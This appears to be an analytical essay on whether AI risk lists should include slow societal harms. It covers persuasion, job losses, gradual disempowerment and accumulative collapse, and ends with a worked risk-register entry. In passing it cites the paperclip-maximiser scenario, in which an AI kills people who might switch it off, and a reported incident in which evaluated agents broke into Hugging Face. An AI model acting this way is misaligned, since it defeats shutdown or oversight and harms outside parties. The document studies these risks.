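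This is good evidence that hidden persuasion does not necessarily build up into a large effect. But the study covered only one policy, and users who rarely mentioned it would have heard few of the arguments. As with the imaginary energy drink, a study of this size is also better at ruling out a large effect than at measuring a tiny one.

Whether small effects build up depends partly on how quickly they fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If 40% of any effect remained after each month, and a person had one equally persuasive conversation every month, the total effect would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of the first conversation rather than grow indefinitely.

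### Call centers

Experiments on individual users cannot measure a societal harm such as lost jobs. Researchers usually have to interpret trends instead, and the same trend can support different explanations.

For example, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, 2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026).

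Both reports could be right. The Philippine figure covers other outsourced office work as well as call centers, and some jobs may have moved there from richer countries. If so, part of the decline in those countries would be due to offshoring rather than AI.

The effect of AI could also be larger than the 5% decline. If employment would otherwise have kept growing by 2% a year, it would have been nearly 6% above its 2023 peak by the fall of 2026, and the shortfall would be about 10%. AI might still be responsible for only part of that. To estimate its share, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted chatbots at different times, as others did with colleges and Facebook.

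The harm to each worker may be modest. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Someone who takes a slightly worse job after a contract ends is unlikely to appear in an incident database, even if a chatbot now answers the calls they used to take.

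## Whether AI risk lists are right to put catastrophic events first

Developers' safety frameworks and the new American laws concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the case for this is strong. Extinction is irreversible. A developer can test for a specific disaster and make someone responsible for preventing it. Slow harms leave time to respond, and other laws already cover many of them.

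### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, and slow harms from AI are certain to kill 100,000 people a year. About 8 billion people are alive, so the extinction risk amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year, eight times the toll of the slow harms. This comparison leaves out the people who would have been born later. It also leaves out that nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it, the way governments learned from the harm done by asbestos and leaded gasoline and banned them.

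The comparison depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 chance, which is only an assumption. If the chance is 1 in a million, the average falls to 8,000 deaths a year, and the slow harms kill more than twelve times as many people.

Experts who disagree about extinction mostly agree on how bad it would be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each conflict. On average, 40% of the roots were disagreements about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values.

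The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and thinks that many good systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, but this disagreement suggests that people could agree extinction is the worst outcome and still rank the risks differently.

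Slow harms can be irreversible too. The damage lead did to children's learning was mostly permanent, so concern about irreversible harm is also a reason to list some slow harms.

### Tests and owners

A developer can measure how much a model helps novices plan a biological attack, and withhold the model if it helps too much. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will weaken a country's institutions. Discrete AI events also happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the evaluation group METR.

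It makes sense to spend more effort on risks that people know how to reduce. But a missing test may only mean that nobody has tried to write one. OpenAI had no standard test for emotional reliance until 2025, when it decided it needed one. Governments can also assign responsibility where nobody naturally has it, as legislatures did when they put agencies in charge of air pollution.

Researchers can already measure some slow harms. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers neglect AI's effects on jobs and learning because they concentrate on misuse and existential risk. They cite a study of online job markets by Demirci and colleagues, which found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for manual work after the release of ChatGPT.

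Hazra and colleagues go further and suggest that disruption to people's working lives may be the greatest immediate risk from AI. The job posts are not enough to support that, because they don't show how large the other risks are.

### Whether there is time

If an AI companion turns out to make people lonelier, its maker can change it, and most of its users will still be alive to benefit. Similarly, governments agreed to control CFCs thirteen years after the first warning, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

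In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people often have either the knowledge to control a technology or the ability to do so, but not both. His best-known summary of this "dilemma of control", included in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He added that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

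*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but they could not have predicted the effects on air quality or social life. Today those effects are clear, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things.

A harm can therefore develop slowly and still be confirmed too late to prevent. Suppose researchers need eight years to show that doctors who use an AI tool lose the ability to work without it, but medical schools stop teaching the older method after five. When the results arrive, three classes of new doctors have never learned the older method, and some of the people who could teach it have retired.

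Collingridge's remedy was to favor decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of what might go wrong. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy also thinks Collingridge exaggerated people's ignorance. With most technologies, people are neither completely ignorant nor informed too late. By 1990, for instance, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of gasoline cars.

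These criticisms get less attention than the dilemma itself. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with Collingridge's work.

The history of leaded gasoline supports Croy's argument. Mansfield Clark warned about the fuel before it went on sale. When the manufacturer later suspended sales, officials had a credible warning and could easily have kept the fuel off the market, but they let sales resume. Slow harms do sometimes leave time to respond, but this case shows that people may not use it.

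### Laws that already apply

Privacy, consumer protection, competition and employment laws apply to companies that use AI, whether or not a risk list mentions the harms those laws cover. For example, an employer who uses software to reject applicants because of their race breaks the same law as one who does it by hand. Adding such harms to every list could duplicate work that regulators already do.

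These laws work best when a victim can identify who caused the harm or a regulator can examine one company at a time, and less well when thousands of companies each contribute a little to it. For instance, competition authorities can act against a company that abuses its dominance, but they can do little if a thousand hospitals each become unable to function without AI.

The argument would also apply to catastrophic events, since murder, hacking and the release of biological weapons were illegal long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. Legislators still added duties for AI developers, because punishing someone after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for preventing it. Punishment can also be a poor substitute for prevention when a harm is slow and hard to reverse.

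### How smaller harms could end in collapse

It may also be a mistake to treat slow harms and catastrophes as competing concerns. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his worries about AI from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) argues against this separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

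Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, describes such a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the classic illustration, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and kills everyone who might switch it off.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. None of these disruptions would be an existential threat alone.

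Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. Personalized propaganda and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens closely, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The catastrophe then unfolds in steps:

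1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts disrupt essential services for billions of people.
3. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse.
4. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
5. Errors in AI systems spread through health care and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
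7. So many systems have failed at once that civilization may never recover.

The trigger in this story is a cyberattack, an acute event that most developers' frameworks already cover. But the slow harms determine how much damage the attack does. Suppose an attack of this size has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year. If a healthy society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing after such an attack, the yearly risk of collapse is 1 in 200,000. If slow harms raise the chance of collapsing to 1 in 100, the yearly risk is 1 in 2,000, which is a hundred times higher. A developer who tested only whether its model could carry out the attack would get the same result in both cases.

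Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so that a local outbreak of COVID-19 could disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that collapse would be permanent, since trade and travel recovered within a few years. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the hypothesis, for example with simulations.

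### A society that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. It argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears, and people's deliberate choices lose much of their force too.

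Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money from work. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of American GDP at about 60% for more than a century. If AI replaces workers, that money will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task, so anyone looking at wages in the early years would see good news.

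Ideologies that badly harmed their followers used to be limited because they needed followers to spread, and communities that adopted them tended to fail. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove that limit. They could also test many versions of a message to find the one that best exploits people's weaknesses.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with automated weapons may remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that depends less on people to "rentier states", which live on revenue from oil or other resources and can give less attention to their citizens.

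Taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think many remedies have this flaw, because they protect people's influence over one institution by relying more heavily on another.

In this account, managers, officials and customers choose AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who refuse lose out to competitors. No AI system has to seek power or disobey anyone. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say over the future. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

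### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out too much of how societies behave. His main objection is that they describe how each harm makes the next one worse, but not how harm can also provoke a response that limits it. People who lose their jobs may strike, vote for new laws or sabotage machines.

Suppose AI makes 1% of a country's important decisions, and that share grows by 20% a year. It will reach 100% in about 25 years. Now suppose public resistance lowers the growth rate by half a percentage point for every percentage point of decisions AI makes. Growth then stops when the share reaches 40%. If resistance is only a fifth as strong, the share still reaches 100%, but later. In this simple model, the outcome depends on how strong the resistance is and whether it stays that strong as AI spreads.

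Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. These movements show that people resist, but he accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived. The 2023 strike by American screenwriters was more successful and won limits on how studios could use AI.

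The strike worked while studios still needed writers, which also illustrates the worry of Kulveit and colleagues. If they are right, resistance will weaken as AI becomes more capable, so people would have to act early.

Jedlička overstates his case when he writes that the feedback in the two papers only reinforces risk. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes temporary recoveries. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and social norms that favor human control, but expect competition to undermine them. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both consider resistance but assume it will usually fail, and Jedlička is right that they give little evidence for that assumption.

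He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls both companies and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that countries that hold back may lose power to those that don't. The strength of that pressure is uncertain.

Resistance would not necessarily make the future safer. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause in anticipation of very advanced AI, possibly before it exists. Such an upheaval could stop dangerous development, but it could also be violent, or fail and leave the existing powers stronger. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have so far, since only people in surviving societies can make that observation. He also does not rule out a sudden AI takeover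 or a long period of gradual disempowerment before any revolt.

### What has evidence and what is conjecture

The arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues rest on premises of very different quality:

| Premise | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will replace workers with AI when it is cheaper | Fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT | Good for some tasks |
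| Failures can spread between connected systems | Power cuts, market crashes, COVID-19 | Good, though societies usually recovered |
| Governments that need citizens less will serve them less | States that live on oil revenue | Suggestive, but these states differ in other ways too |
| Power in one area can buy power in another | The tobacco industry's influence on laws and public attitudes | Good, though later laws reduced that influence |
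| AI will be able to replace people in nearly every role | Rapid progress in AI | A forecast |
| People will fail to stop or reverse their loss of influence | No direct evidence | Conjecture |

The claim that a serious harm would become an existential catastrophe depends on the premises with the least evidence. If people can regain the influence they lose, gradual disempowerment is still a large societal harm, but it is not comparable to extinction.

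Neither a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI nor a gradual takeover has a precedent, so a lack of precedent cannot justify listing sudden takeovers and leaving out gradual ones. Cyberattacks and epidemics have happened many times, so the evidence for putting them near the top of a list is better than the evidence for either kind of takeover.

### Resilience

Some preparations are useful whichever forecast turns out to be right. A hospital that can still work on paper will cope better with a cyberattack, a faulty software update or the failure of an AI tool. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this kind of resilience should become central to managing AI risks, and call it "the most neglected component today".

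They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. In that case, some people will have access to a model without good safeguards, so making models safe can be only one of several defenses. They also expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. If this view is right, society will have more time to respond to slow harms than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is also a forecast.

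The claim that resilience has been neglected needs some qualification. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Kapoor and colleagues also made the claim while announcing a new research group that will work on resilience, so they have a reason to emphasize how little others have done.

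However, committing money to defenses does not guarantee that they will work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

Resilience is a better answer to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to gradual disempowerment. In her scenario, systems break, and backups would limit the damage. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, businesses and governments may work very efficiently while people lose control of them. Making those institutions sturdier could make them harder to change, so people would also need to keep the power to overrule them.

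### Priority and inclusion

Debates about catastrophic risk often run together how much priority slow harms deserve and whether they should be on the list at all.

Whether AI risk lists should put catastrophic events first depends on forecasts that people dispute and can't yet settle. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 100 should probably spend most of a safety budget on preventing it, but someone who thinks it is 1 in a million should not.

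People need to agree on much less to include a harm than to rank it. Two people who disagree about the ranking could both accept that a slow harm is plausible, would be serious, and falls within the list's scope. If it goes on the list, even in tenth place, somebody at least has to look at the evidence from time to time and can move it up if the evidence gets worse.

Adding a harm to a list still creates work, especially when a law requires companies to test for everything listed. Some warnings about slow harms have also been wrong. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave slow harms out, as long as another institution is responsible for them and nobody mistakes the law for a complete list of harms.

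Extinction is irreversible and slow harms may allow more time to respond, which are both good reasons to put extinction first. Neither justifies leaving slow harms off the list, and people can use the extra time only if they are watching for the harm. If there is no test for a harm, it makes sense not to set a threshold yet, but people have to identify a hazard before they can work out how to measure it. Coverage by other laws is a better reason to leave a harm off, but only if those laws actually cover it.

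## How to write slow harms into an AI risk list

Researchers often list the loss of human autonomy as a risk of AI, but a developer who copied those words into a safety framework would not know what to measure or when to act. A useful entry describes a harm precisely enough that someone could look for it, and names who must respond.

Methods that list risks by looking for failures are little help with slow harms, because a slow harm may involve no failure. Heavy reliance on AI assistants for personal advice is a good test case for other methods, because every answer may be sensible and any harm would come from years of asking.

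### What changes if nearly everyone uses it

An adoption prompt asks what would happen if nearly everyone used a product for ten years. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024), recommends discussing a future in which people use the technology at scale. Andrews draws on research that divides an everyday habit into a thing, the skills and rules for using it, and what it means to people. For example, someone who buys an electric car also has to learn to plan around its range, and may have to rethink what makes a car look rugged or luxurious.

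For personal advice, a team might ask:

- What does the assistant replace? Perhaps a call to a sister or a talk with a colleague.
- Which skills do people stop practicing? Perhaps asking for help, or listening to an unwelcome answer.
- What did the old habit mean? Asking a friend for advice can be a sign of trust, so a friendship might weaken even if the assistant gives better advice.
- Who else is affected? The sister gets fewer calls, and may feel less able to call about her own problems, even if she has never used an assistant.

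Such questions could have helped with levees, but not with CFCs, whose danger depended on chemistry that nobody yet knew. The answers are also guesses rather than evidence, like many of the claims made by critics of comic books. Andrews applied the approach to four past technologies and considers the results only suggestive, so the questions are best used to find candidates for a list, which can then be examined with other methods.

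### Adding up the pressures

Cumulative effects assessment comes from environmental law. It starts with something worth protecting, such as the fish in a river, and adds up everything that harms it, whereas an ordinary assessment starts with a project, such as a power plant, and estimates the project's effects on its surroundings.

*The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) shows why cumulative effects matter, using the example of a stream where fish are unharmed as long as people take no more than 70% of the water. If one project takes 40% and another takes 35%, each would be harmless alone, but together they would take 75% and devastate the fish.

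The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook for American agencies, lists eleven steps. In condensed form, an analyst has to:

1. choose what to protect, and set the area and period to study
2. list the other past, present and likely future pressures on it
3. find out how much pressure it can withstand, and record its condition as a baseline
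4. work out how the pressures combine, since the total may be more or less than their sum
5. judge whether the total is significant, and change the project if it is
6. monitor what happens and adjust

For AI advice, the thing to protect might be people's ability to get help from each other. The pressures on it would include assistants from several companies, long working hours and more people living alone. A developer that studied only its own assistant might find a negligible effect, just as an assessment of a single water project would.

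The method has a poor record. The handbook cites a study of 89 short assessments that American agencies announced in the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies were producing about 45,000 short assessments a year and only 450 full ones, so the combined harm from small projects could easily go unnoticed.

Duinker and Greig concluded that the Canadian practice of the time did more harm than good, because it could lead people to believe that somebody was protecting the environment. They based this on two decades of experience, not a systematic review. They blamed several problems that AI developers would also face. Companies do assessments to get a project approved, they can't always obtain other companies' plans, and scientists often don't know where the threshold for serious harm lies. Ten years later,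 in *Looking Up, Down and Sideways*, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016) still found the practice weak, although the two judgments aren't independent because Duinker co-wrote both papers.

American law has since moved away from the method. The Council rescinded its government-wide rules in 2025, according to *NEPA Without CEQ* (Behimer and Courchesne, 2026). In May 2025, the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a project need not evaluate the effects of separate projects. The agency in that case was reviewing an 88-mile railroad and did not have to study the extra oil drilling the line might encourage. Harvard EELP, an environmental law program, reports that agencies' new procedures generally limit which effects the agencies must analyze.

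Duinker and Greig mainly proposed assessing whole regions instead of single projects. The equivalent for AI would be a public body that examines all the assistants in a country together.

### Working back from a loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering and needs no broken part. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to prevent, and the conditions that could lead to them.
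2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, including the feedback that each controller receives.
3. Identify control actions that would be unsafe, including a failure to act.
4. Work out how each could come about.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted STPA to AI. They point out that a system could cause a loss even if every AI in it operated exactly as trained. The losses can include economic collapse or authoritarian control, so an analyst can start from a societal harm. They wrote AI-related prompts for each part of the control diagram and demonstrated them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They also cite two other 2025 papers, by Mylius and by Ayvali, that apply STPA to AI systems.

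Suppose the loss is that people end up with nobody to turn to. The developer controls the assistant through training and updates, and its only feedback is users' ratings and how often they return. An update makes the assistant warmer, both measures rise, and the developer concludes that users are better off. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the diagram shows that the developer gets no information about whether users still talk to their friends, so the analyst would recommend collecting it.

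STPA depends on somebody listing the right losses at the start. Barrett and colleagues mainly studied a simple system in its operating phase, and say they have not yet fully dealt with systems that have many AI agents or no single controller. This seriously limits STPA's use for societal harms, because nobody controls how a whole country seeks advice.

### Scoring a slow harm beside an accident

A team that scores harms only by probability and damage can say little about a harm when nobody knows either. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) uses eight criteria. The ratings below are invented to show how two very different harms can appear side by side.

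| Criterion | Cyberattack on a power grid | Heavy reliance on AI for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Possible damage | High | Unknown |
| Probability | Low | Unknown |
| Remaining uncertainty | Medium | High |
| Geographic spread | One region | Worldwide |
| Persistence | Weeks | Years |
| Irreversibility | Low | Medium |
| Delay | Minutes | Years |
| Potential for public conflict | High | Medium |

Klinke and Renn sort risks into six classes named after figures from Greek myth. "Cassandra" risks are likely and very damaging, but the harm comes so late that people ignore the warnings. The delay makes these risks seem safe, and people use the hope that somebody will find a remedy in time as an excuse for doing nothing.

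Reliance on AI advice is a slow risk, but it would not yet be a Cassandra risk because nobody knows how likely or damaging it is. It fits better in the "Pythia" class, for which Klinke and Renn recommend precaution and research. If research showed that the harm was common and serious, it would move to Cassandra. If the harm proved small but the public remained alarmed, it would become a "Medusa" risk, like electromagnetic fields. Otherwise it could join the normal risks that regulators handle by weighing costs against benefits. Klinke and Renn want risks to reach that normal range and do not expect to eliminate them.

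The criteria do not produce a single score, and two panels could rate the same harm differently. Klinke and Renn accept that classification is not a purely scientific task, and recommend that experts, officials and affected people discuss disputed cases. An entry that said only "climate change" would also be hard to classify, because Klinke and Renn put sudden climate change in the Pythia class and gradual climate change in the Cassandra class.

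### A worked entry

Suppose a developer plans to give its assistant a permanent memory of everything users tell it about their families, health and money. The developer expects the assistant to give better advice, but people might also come to rely on the assistant more. All the numbers in this entry are invented.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Harm | People who rely on an assistant for personal advice drift away from those they used to ask, until they have nobody to turn to |
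| People exposed | 4 million adults who already ask an assistant for personal advice every week, and their friends and relatives |
| Measure | The share of weekly advice seekers who say they have nobody to ask for help with a serious personal problem |
| Baseline | 10% in a survey before the release, repeated a year later in towns that do not yet have the new memory |
| Trigger for review | After a year, the share is at least 1.4 percentage points higher in towns that have the memory |
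| Who must act | The developer stops the release from spreading and proposes changes within 90 days; the consumer regulator decides whether they are enough |
| Removal | The survey rules out a difference of more than 1 point, and for five years the share rises no faster among weekly advice seekers than among other adults |

The survey covers weekly advice seekers because an effect on them would be diluted in a survey of all adults. If only one adult in ten becomes a heavy user, the share of heavy users with nobody to turn to would have to rise by 20 points to raise the share among all adults by 2 points. If half of the weekly advice seekers become heavy users, a 4-point rise among those heavy users would raise the weekly group's share by 2 points.

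By the standard formula, researchers need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. But people in the same town tend to be alike, for example because a large employer has closed, so a hundred people from one town give less information than a hundred from different towns. A common correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ measures how alike they are. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.01, the required sample nearly doubles, to 77 towns in each group.

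The trigger is 1.4 points because survey results vary by chance. If the true difference and the trigger were both 2 points, about half of all surveys would miss the difference. A trigger of 1.4 points catches a true difference of 2 points about 80% of the time, and a harmless memory has only about a 2% chance of setting it off.

Removing the entry takes more evidence. Researchers would need about 280 towns in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than 1 point if the memory is harmless. Even then, the result would apply only to the new memory, because people in both groups already use the older assistant. The five-year condition covers the older assistant too, but less reliably, because people who seek advice weekly may differ from other adults in many ways.

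The survey could also show an improvement. If the assistant encouraged lonely people to call their friends, the share with nobody to turn to might fall to 8%.

A developer may be unable to fix the harm alone, particularly if people use several companies' assistants. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023) requires a company that cannot carry out a remedy to identify who has the authority to do so and summarize any commitments they have made. The same rule would suit an AI risk list. In the example, only the regulator could require all the companies to change their products.

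### Who can collect the data

Lange (2026) observes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that someone who reads their own conversations one at a time is unlikely to notice a drift over months, but the developer may see it in aggregate records. Lange argues that developers of assistants that people use long-term have duties like those of a trustee, including a duty to find out about gradual harms. By this argument, a developer who could have detected a pattern and did not would be at fault even if nothing could have prevented the harm. This is an ethical argument, not a description of current law, and legal scholars disagree about whether digital companies should have such duties.

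Lange recommends monitoring aggregate data, setting thresholds that respond to gradual change, writing rules on who does what when monitoring finds a problem, and having independent review. The reviewers would also check any claim that monitoring costs too much. Without independent reviewers, the developer would both supply the evidence and benefit from a reassuring result.

Usage records are best for measuring exposure. They show how many people ask for advice and how often, but not whether those people have friends. They also cover only one company's products, so they can miss heavy users. Suppose heavy use means asking for advice on at least five days a week. Someone who asks three companies' assistants on two days each, six days in all, is a heavy user, but each company's records show only two days of use.

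An independent survey can cover all assistants and include people who use none. But people misremember how often they use a product, and the loneliest may be the least likely to answer. Researchers could link volunteers' survey answers to their usage records, although volunteers may not be typical.

A staggered release provides the comparison group that neither source has. Facebook's spread from college to college created such a group by accident, but a developer can do better by choosing at random which towns get the memory first. Releasing it to randomly chosen individuals would be simpler and need about half as many people, but it could miss the effect on the sister who no longer gets calls, because she may be in the comparison group while her brother has the memory. Comparing towns captures more of these indirect effects.

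The people in the second group have to wait a year for something that might help them. A rival could also release a similar memory feature everywhere in the meantime, which would spoil the comparison and penalize the developer for its caution. A regulator could prevent this by setting the same schedule for every company. But the comparison would reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear only if some places waited that long.

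### Objections to longer lists

The number of slow harms a team can imagine has no obvious limit. Duinker and Greig describe early environmental assessments that tried to cover everything and spread the effort so thinly that few subjects got proper attention. The Council on Environmental Quality advised analysts to "count what counts". The entry format helps by requiring a measure and a responsible person for each harm, which discourages casual additions. Its removal rule also lets the list shrink. But measuring every harm on the list could still be expensive. At $20 an interview, two rounds of the survey in the example would cost about $600,000, and fifty such entries would cost about $30 million. One survey could serve several entries, but somebody would still have to decide which harms deserve the money.

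Critics could also object that entries such as "loss of autonomy" are too vague to test. Requiring a measure for each entry addresses this, but the measure can define the harm too narrowly. People in the example could keep all their friends and still lose confidence in their own judgment, and the survey would miss it. When nobody has a good measure yet, a developer could put the harm on a separate list, with a deadline for developing a measure and a person responsible for doing so. That is better than leaving the harm out because it can't be measured, though some harms might stay on the separate list for years.

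False alarms become more likely as a list grows. If fifty entries each have a 2% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there will be one a year on average. A false alarm does limited damage if the trigger leads only to a review and a temporary pause, with stronger evidence required for a permanent ban. But news of a review could frighten people before the review is finished, and a reassuring result might not convince them. For risks that alarm the public more than the evidence warrants, Klinke and Renn recommend independent institutions that people trust and a role for affected people in decisions, both of which take years to establish.

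Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Lange accepts that monitoring for harms users cannot see also gives a developer power over them. The entry can reduce the intrusion by stating exactly what the developer may collect. For example, it could allow a count of the days on which each user asked for personal advice, but not the conversations themselves. Software would still have to read the conversations to identify which ones included such requests.

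A developer could avoid the problem by designing an assistant whose conversations it cannot read. Lange distinguishes a design that protects users from one that a developer chose in order not to know, and wants developers to document their reasons so that others can check them. But those reasons are hard to verify. If the design does protect users, researchers have to rely on surveys and staggered release, which require people's consent but not access to their conversations.
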